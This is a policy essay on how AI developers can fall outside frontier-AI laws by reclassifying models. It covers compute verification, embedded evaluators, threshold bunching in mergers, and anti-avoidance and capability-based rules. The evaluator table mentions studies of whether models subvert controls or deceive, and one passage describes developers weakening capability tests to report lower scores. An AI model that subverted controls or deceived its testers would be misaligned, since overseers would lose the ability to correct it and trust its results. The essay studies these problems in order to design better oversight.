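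A cloud provider has better information, since it knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. If a customer rented 10,000 H100s for 94 days, those chips could perform at most about 8 × 10^25 operations, so the customer couldn't have crossed the state threshold with them alone. Renting 20,000 chips for the same period would allow up to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, but the bill wouldn't show how fast the chips ran, or whether the customer used them to train one model, train several, or answer users' requests. Billing records can therefore rule out a crossing more easily than they can prove one. A customer can also rent from several providers, and developers such as Google own their data centres. Some cloud companies have invested in AI developers, so they may be reluctant to report them.

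Technical verification could fill some of these gaps. Training a model and answering requests with it tend to produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, so meters could help tell them apart. Chips can also produce a signed record of the software they run. A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training, and an inspector could rerun short segments of the training to check that the described process leads from one copy to the next.

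Some AI chips can already produce signed records, and researchers have tested the repetition method on small models. Using it on a frontier run is much harder, because small numerical differences between machines build up and inspectors would need access to the developer's code and data. Reinforcement learning also mixes training with generating answers, which makes the two harder to tell apart by power use. The method is still mostly at the research stage, and none of the four AI laws depends on it. Even a perfect count of operations wouldn't show which ones were training, so the lawyers in California could still argue that 1 × 10^25 of them were not.

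### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, ideally with about as much access as an employee. The evaluator could see facts that decide a model's category, such as its training logs and who uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face attack. Apollo does embedded work itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

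Both Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of access in September 2026. Later that month they and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators very different terms.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". The team received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can describe in general terms what Anthropic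 removed and say whether it agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Some other evaluators get narrower access and need permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly. METR may therefore learn a model's training compute while readers of its reports don't. A statement from METR on whether it agreed with Anthropic's classification could still be useful. The exclusion of privileged material could be a bigger obstacle, since that material may include the lawyers' reasons for choosing a category.

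OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. The table gives the main terms.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert controls during training, tests and internal use, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; access to selected models, data and researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a separate test of monitoring is planned | Sets its own priorities within that run |
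| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of assessors' teams and chooses which employees the assessors can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. It also quotes OpenAI's reply that assessors can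 ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concluded that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, though it plausibly satisfies the White House accord. He still welcomed it because OpenAI had acted voluntarily and the assessors were credible. The terms he quotes give Apollo some independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

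None of the four has the stated task of checking the legal category of each OpenAI model. METR could learn a lot about the largest reinforcement learning run without finding out whether another run had crossed a threshold. An evaluator needs a complete list of runs, and a way to check it against the company's chip use, to catch a missing model.

Evaluators also have little time. METR and another nonprofit had three researchers on site at OpenAI for six days in total after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as less reliable than human researchers. Evaluators' financial ties to a laboratory can matter too. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic funds the work of Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and already had a business partnership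 with the firm. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

### The cases nobody hears about

A successful reclassification leaves no filing for anyone to examine. The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 became public because anyone could see that Google and OpenAI had released the models without safety reports. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint relied on OpenAI's own system card. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and told OpenAI. None of these cases began with a regulator inspecting a training run.

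The number of known cases doesn't establish how common reclassification is. Five known cases would suggest about ten in total if outsiders notice half of all doubtful classifications, but 250 if they notice one in fifty. Nobody knows what proportion outsiders notice, though it is probably much higher for public releases than for internal models. Some of the known cases may not be reclassifications, since a company's reading of the rule may turn out to be right.

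Public disputes also make the more open companies look worse. OpenAI's critics had a published system card to dispute. A competitor that left out the same safeguards without publishing anything might have escaped criticism. Counting complaints against each company would partly measure how much each one discloses.

Missing reports are not evidence of hidden avoidance either, because most AI developers never train a model anywhere near 10^26 operations and so have nothing to file. Tax authorities can estimate how much people underreport by auditing a random sample of returns. Auditing a random sample of AI filings would likewise show how accurate they are, but it would miss developers that had decided not to file.

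## How rules can be written to resist reclassification

Anyone drafting a rule for frontier models has to choose between a bright line and a standard. A bright line is a fixed test, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations, that gives the same result whoever applies it. A standard, such as "primary purpose", requires someone to judge each case. Bright lines are easy to apply, but companies can see exactly how to stay under them. Standards are harder to escape because nobody knows exactly where they end, though that uncertainty is equally a problem for companies that want to comply.

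*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, treats thresholds as practical compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

Bright lines also go out of date. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. Ordinary computers soon met this definition, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the unit itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Compute thresholds for AI can instead miss capable models as algorithms improve. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate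 risk".

### What companies do near a threshold

The best evidence on how companies respond to a review threshold comes from mergers. American companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a merger above a certain value, so the agencies can check whether it would harm competition. Congress raised the threshold to $50 million in 2000, and the FTC now adjusts it every year.

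Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, examined 19,886 American deals announced between 2001 and early 2020. They sorted the deals into $2.5 million bands on either side of each year's threshold. The number of deals should change smoothly from band to band, so they estimated the number in each band from the average of its two neighbours. They expected 121 deals just below the threshold and found 176, and expected 141 just above it and found 96.

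This method exaggerates the gap somewhat because it uses each of the two bands to estimate the other. Drawing a straight line between the next bands out would put the excess below the threshold at about a third instead of 45 percent. That is still large and within the study's reported range of 28 to 45 percent.

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) also tests whether something other than the threshold could explain the pattern. Of 50 invented thresholds, only one produced a more significant jump than the real one. Deals did not cluster below the following year's threshold, and there was no cluster among hotel and property deals, which never need a filing. The cluster also moved each year when the threshold moved.

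The contracts suggest how companies kept deals below the threshold. Deals just below it more often included earnouts (later payments that depend on how the business performs), which leave room for judgement in valuing the deal. Buyers paid less for private companies in these deals, but more often paid in cash and gave the seller's chief executive a job.

The study can't identify which of the 176 deals had been adjusted, and the excess of 55 is a tiny share of all the deals. Another study, of kidney dialysis companies, found no gathering and attributed this to the legal risk of deliberate avoidance. But the behaviour also occurs outside mergers. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue, and *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found firms gathering just below that figure.

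Some AI developers therefore probably take thresholds into account when planning training runs, but the merger study can't show how many. The agencies can try to block a merger, whereas a developer that crosses 10^26 operations in California mostly has to publish and file documents, so it has less to gain from staying below the threshold. Companies can also shrink a deal by changing how they pay the chief executive, which wouldn't shrink a training run. Nobody could repeat the study for AI now, because there are too few large models and outsiders have only rough estimates of their compute.

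### Adding up related runs and companies

A developer can stay below a threshold by dividing its work among several runs or companies. Counting related runs together prevents this. The state laws already count later training of the same model and include affiliates' revenue, but they are less clear about two companies that each contribute part of the compute. A legislature could settle this by attributing the total compute to every company that shares in the resulting model.

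Companies would have to exchange compute records with their partners. A carelessly written rule could also cover the wrong developers. For example, a laboratory that trains 20 separate experimental models with 6 × 10^24 operations each has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total, but each model is far below the state threshold. The rule should therefore add up only the runs that contribute to the same model.

Tests of affiliation can also fail. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer wanted to buy Koppers, an American chemical and construction company. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), Beazer bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares, just under the $15 million merger threshold. It then bought more through a new partnership with two financial institutions. No partner owned half of the partnership, so under the rule it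 had no parent company. Beazer later paid $760,000 to settle the government's lawsuit. A joint venture between three AI laboratories could escape a test based on majority ownership in the same way.

### Following a model's descent

A rule on descent extends the duties on one model to the models that developers make from it. It addresses distillation and cases where a second company continues the first one's training. SB 1047 would have applied to a "covered model derivative", including a copy of a covered model that somebody had lightly fine-tuned or combined with other software. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the original model itself had to be above the threshold, so the bill would not have covered a chain of models that all stayed below it.

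Much of the burden would fall on the thousands of small developers who adapt popular open models but had no part in making the originals. A minimum cost threshold, like the one in New York's abandoned clause on distilled models, would exempt nearly all of them.

It can also be hard to prove that one model descends from another. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists pruning, quantization and distillation as ways to derive a smaller model from a larger one. Pruning removes some of a model's weights, and quantization stores them less precisely, so an inspector could compare the result with the original. But a distilled model learns from the larger model's outputs and may start with new weights. Its training data may also mix outputs from several models with ordinary web pages, some of them written by AI. A rule that counted any trace of another model's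 output as descent would soon cover almost every new language model.

### Triggers based on capability

A capability trigger covers a model based on what it can do, so a developer can't avoid it by training more efficiently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of benchmarks. Because the definition includes systems, it also accounts for improvements from giving a model better tools. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date.

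A capability trigger is also worth considering because a model can become dangerous when it uses more compute to answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes that use training compute and finds that none attaches a duty to the compute used in answering. A capability test would catch such a model if the testers let it use enough compute.

Developers usually run capability tests themselves, so a company could give its model one attempt at each problem, little time and no tools, and truthfully report a score below the rule's threshold. The rule would have to specify the test conditions, and regulators would have to update them as developers found better ways to use their models. Capability tests also come too late for duties that should apply during training.

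Under a relative definition, a model that can help with a cyberattack might leave the category a year later because competitors have released better ones, even though it can still help with the attack just as well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises a different objection, that tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones. It proposes keeping compute as the trigger and using capability tests to adjust the threshold.

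### Duties on the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A covered company would then keep its duties whether it called its next model an update, a preview or an internal tool. Applying the rules to developers is therefore the most useful single remedy for disputes about labels.

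A rule that covers only large developers may require a large company to do paperwork on harmless models while missing a small company with a dangerous one. Its coverage also depends on how it defines a large developer. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors but sells nothing is below the states' revenue threshold of $500 million. A threshold based on research and computing spending would cover that laboratory, unless a partner paid for the computing and the rule had no way to add the partner's spending to the laboratory's.

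Covering the company doesn't remove every argument about its models. If the law requires a report on each new model, somebody still has to decide which models are new and when the report is due. A general duty to maintain a safety framework is less vulnerable to relabelling, because it doesn't depend on a particular release. The state laws require both a report for each new model and a framework for each large developer.

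### Narrower exemptions

Small changes in the wording of an exemption can greatly change what it covers. California's exclusion for evaluation depends on a "primary purpose", while the EU's research exemption requires a "sole purpose". If California also required a sole purpose, a trial with 300 businesses would count as a deployment as soon as one of them used the model for its ordinary work. A regulator would only have to find one such use, rather than weigh two purposes against each other. American merger law has a similarly narrow exemption, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption Rules*, for share purchases made "solely for the purpose of investment".

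The strict wording would also penalise honest mixed use. A security firm that tested a model for faults and then used it to repair one of its own systems would lose the exemption. Developers might respond by keeping outside testers away. A company could also split one project into a "research" model and a nearly identical commercial one.

Numerical limits avoid some arguments about whether a release is exempt from review. An exemption for up to 50 outside users over 60 days would be easier to check than one without numbers, though it would need a rule against running one 60-day trial after another.

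### Notice before training

If developers must notify a regulator before they start training, they can't hide a model from the regulator simply by never releasing it. They also have to declare its category before they know how well it performs. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act explains that advance notice is feasible because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing resources beforehand.

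Early notice requires companies to disclose sensitive commercial plans to the regulator, and some filings will concern runs that never happen. It can also fail if a company plans its training in stages and announces only the first. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring a one-page notice at a lower threshold, such as 5 × 10^25 operations, and keeping the full duties at 10^26.

The company whose lawyers left out 1 × 10^25 operations of data generation and arrived at 9.6 × 10^25 would have had to send the short notice with or without those operations. The state would then know about the model and could ask how the company had calculated the total. A company could still stop just short of the lower threshold, but it would have to give up half its training compute to avoid sending a one-page notice.

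### Review in doubtful cases

Under the last of these remedies, a model goes to review when it is unclear whether the law covers it. Developers then gain nothing by reading an unclear law in their own favour, much as the German constitutional court removed that advantage by resolving doubts in favour of parliament. The American law on toxic chemicals gets a similar result with a list. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that nobody may make a "new chemical substance" without a licence, and that any substance missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list is new by definition, so a manufacturer gains nothing by arguing that its chemical closely resembles a familiar one.

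An AI regulator could keep a list of models it understands well and classify every other large model as frontier. Models would leave the frontier category as the regulator became familiar with them. The drawback is that harmless models would queue for review by a small office.

A chemical also has a fixed identity, but developers often update their models, so the regulator would have to decide how much change makes a listed model new. California's term "substantially modified" already leaves that question unanswered. A presumption in favour of review has no effect if the company is sure that it falls outside the law, because nobody else learns of the case.

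### Two laws against avoidance

All these remedies require drafters to anticipate how a company might fall outside a rule. An anti-avoidance rule is more general because it applies to any arrangement with a forbidden purpose or effect.

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Suppose a customer has $19,000 and deposits half on Monday and half on Tuesday so that the bank won't file a report. The customer has committed a crime, even though both deposits are real and the money may be honestly earned. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or the deposits are part of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. A shopkeeper who deposits the day's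 takings of $9,500 every evening has done nothing wrong, so a prosecutor has to prove the purpose.

Under the merger rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), the agencies disregard any device meant to avoid notification and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction". The companies must then make whatever filing the actual deal requires.

Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016 shows how a deal can be structured to postpone review. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended on 31 March, which left no time for a merger review. It sold the voting shares to a specially created company for $900, while Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options to buy the rest. Canon filed for review later and took control in December after clearance. The US government sued in 2019, and each company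 paid $2.5 million to settle.

FTC staff later reduced the test to whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba did need the money, but it got the money in time only because the filing came late. A structure chosen to save tax would not have been a device for avoidance, even if it happened to delay the filing.

The staff also said that someone who really does buy shares worth less than the threshold breaks no rule, even if the aim is to avoid a review, because the substance of the purchase is below the threshold too. This limit helps explain how so many deals could cluster below the threshold while an anti-avoidance rule was in force.

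Lawyers still disagree about less obvious cases. In December 2025 the chip company Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a smaller chipmaker, and hired its chief executive and core engineers. Neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring staff requires a merger filing. In March 2026 two senators suggested that the arrangement might have been designed to avoid a filing. The law firm HSF Kramer disagrees, because Groq stayed in business and could still license its technology to others. The firm accepts that a licence might be non-exclusive in name only, for example if the seller dissolved afterwards.

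Official advice can change too. In 2003, FTC staff said that special dividends (one-off payments to shareholders) could never be a device for avoidance, but they later withdrew that assurance.

### An anti-avoidance rule for AI

A similar rule for AI might read: "If a developer gives a training run, model or release a particular form in order to avoid or delay a review, the regulator may disregard the form and apply this law to what the developer has actually done." Following the merger rule, the regulator would have to prove that the activity is in substance one the law covers, and that the benefit the developer sought from the form came from avoiding or delaying the review.

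The regulator would probably fail on both points against the company from the earlier example, which trained an unreleased teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sold a distilled student with a total of 7 × 10^24. The student is cheaper to run, which is a benefit unrelated to any review. It is also a small model in substance, like a share purchase that really is below the threshold. The regulator's case would be stronger if the student were as large and capable as its teacher and saved nothing in running costs, but it would still have to persuade a court that the two were in substance one model. A rule on descent would suit distillation much better because it doesn't depend on the company's reasons.

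The rule would work better on a release labelled "experimental". Suppose a company gives 100 million people free access to a model and publishes the safety report three weeks later. In substance, the public already has the model. If the company released it before the report was ready in order to get ahead of a competitor, the benefit came from the delay, as Toshiba's did. Having a real commercial reason would not be a defence.

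If the label was there only to warn users about faults, and the report had been ready on time, there would be nothing to disregard. Cases between that and clear avoidance are harder to judge. One useful sign of avoidance would be that the company dropped the label as soon as it published the report, without changing the model. HSF Kramer similarly lists changes to a deal's structure after clearance as a sign of avoidance.

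In California, a regulator might not need such a rule for this release, because giving 100 million people access is probably already a deployment. The rule would help most where a company relied on the exclusion for evaluation and both purposes were plausible. But the regulator would then have to determine the company's purpose, much as under the exclusion, and the evidence would be in the company's internal messages.

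### The case against wider rules

Existing thresholds will cover many more models even if nobody tightens them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
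| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast assumes that the compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year and that developers will divide it among models of different sizes as they did from 2017 to 2023. Its data included only well-known models, so its medians may be too low. But some of the models will never be available in the EU or the United States, so the laws there may not apply to them. The forecast also predates much of the shift towards reasoning training, which could change how developers spend their compute.

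Lower thresholds and rules on descent would further increase the number of models covered. Maldonado calls the cost of covering harmless models a "compliance tax" and argues that a category designed for exceptional models loses its purpose when it includes hundreds. Small developers have fewer lawyers and testers to share the work. Kumar and Manning also note that the rules could discourage developers from releasing large models in a market, so users there might get them late or not at all.

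Legal uncertainty is a stronger objection to the anti-avoidance rule than to a wider bright line. HSF Kramer argues that companies don't have to arrange a merger so that they must report it, and compares this with a taxpayer's right to reduce a tax bill. Under the rule, a developer that chose a smaller model to save money might have to defend that decision years later. Official guidance on a federal law would help less than it once did, because American courts have not had to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute since 2024.

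A rule that depends on a company's purpose could also discourage companies from keeping records. If an engineer writes that a planned run is close to the threshold, the message may later be used as evidence of avoidance, so lawyers would tell staff not to discuss thresholds in writing. A company that debated the question openly and made an honest choice could look guiltier than one that kept no record.

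Several of these burdens depend on how the rule is drafted. If ten developers train 81 models between them, each developer still needs only one safety framework. Revenue thresholds can spare small developers the most expensive duties. A threshold can also move with the technology. Kumar and Manning forecast that a category covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would take in roughly the same number of new models each year through 2028, about 14 to 16. But a moving threshold would release some models while they were still dangerous, and the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run.

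### Compute as a first filter

Some supporters of compute thresholds would use them only to decide which models must be tested. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, proposes a two-stage system. Developers would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, but the government would restrict a model only if the results justified it. If a generation of models proved safe, the regulator could raise the threshold.

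The argument for filtering models by compute is mainly about cost. Without a filter, somebody would have to run expensive tests on every new model. According to Transformer, many start-ups would not survive that. Other filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a high compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers.

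Transformer also doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is reasonable, but a company can stay below a threshold without lying, by choosing a favourable way to count. Transformer is more open to changing the threshold itself, and suggests counting reinforcement learning, or even inference, and reviving SB 1047's clause on models with similar capabilities, which it admits was "a bit of a fudge".

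When compute is used only as a filter, wrongly flagging a harmless model burdens its developer much less, because the model goes through a round of tests and then faces no restrictions. But a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested, so this approach still needs a second way to select models for testing, such as the European Commission's power of designation.
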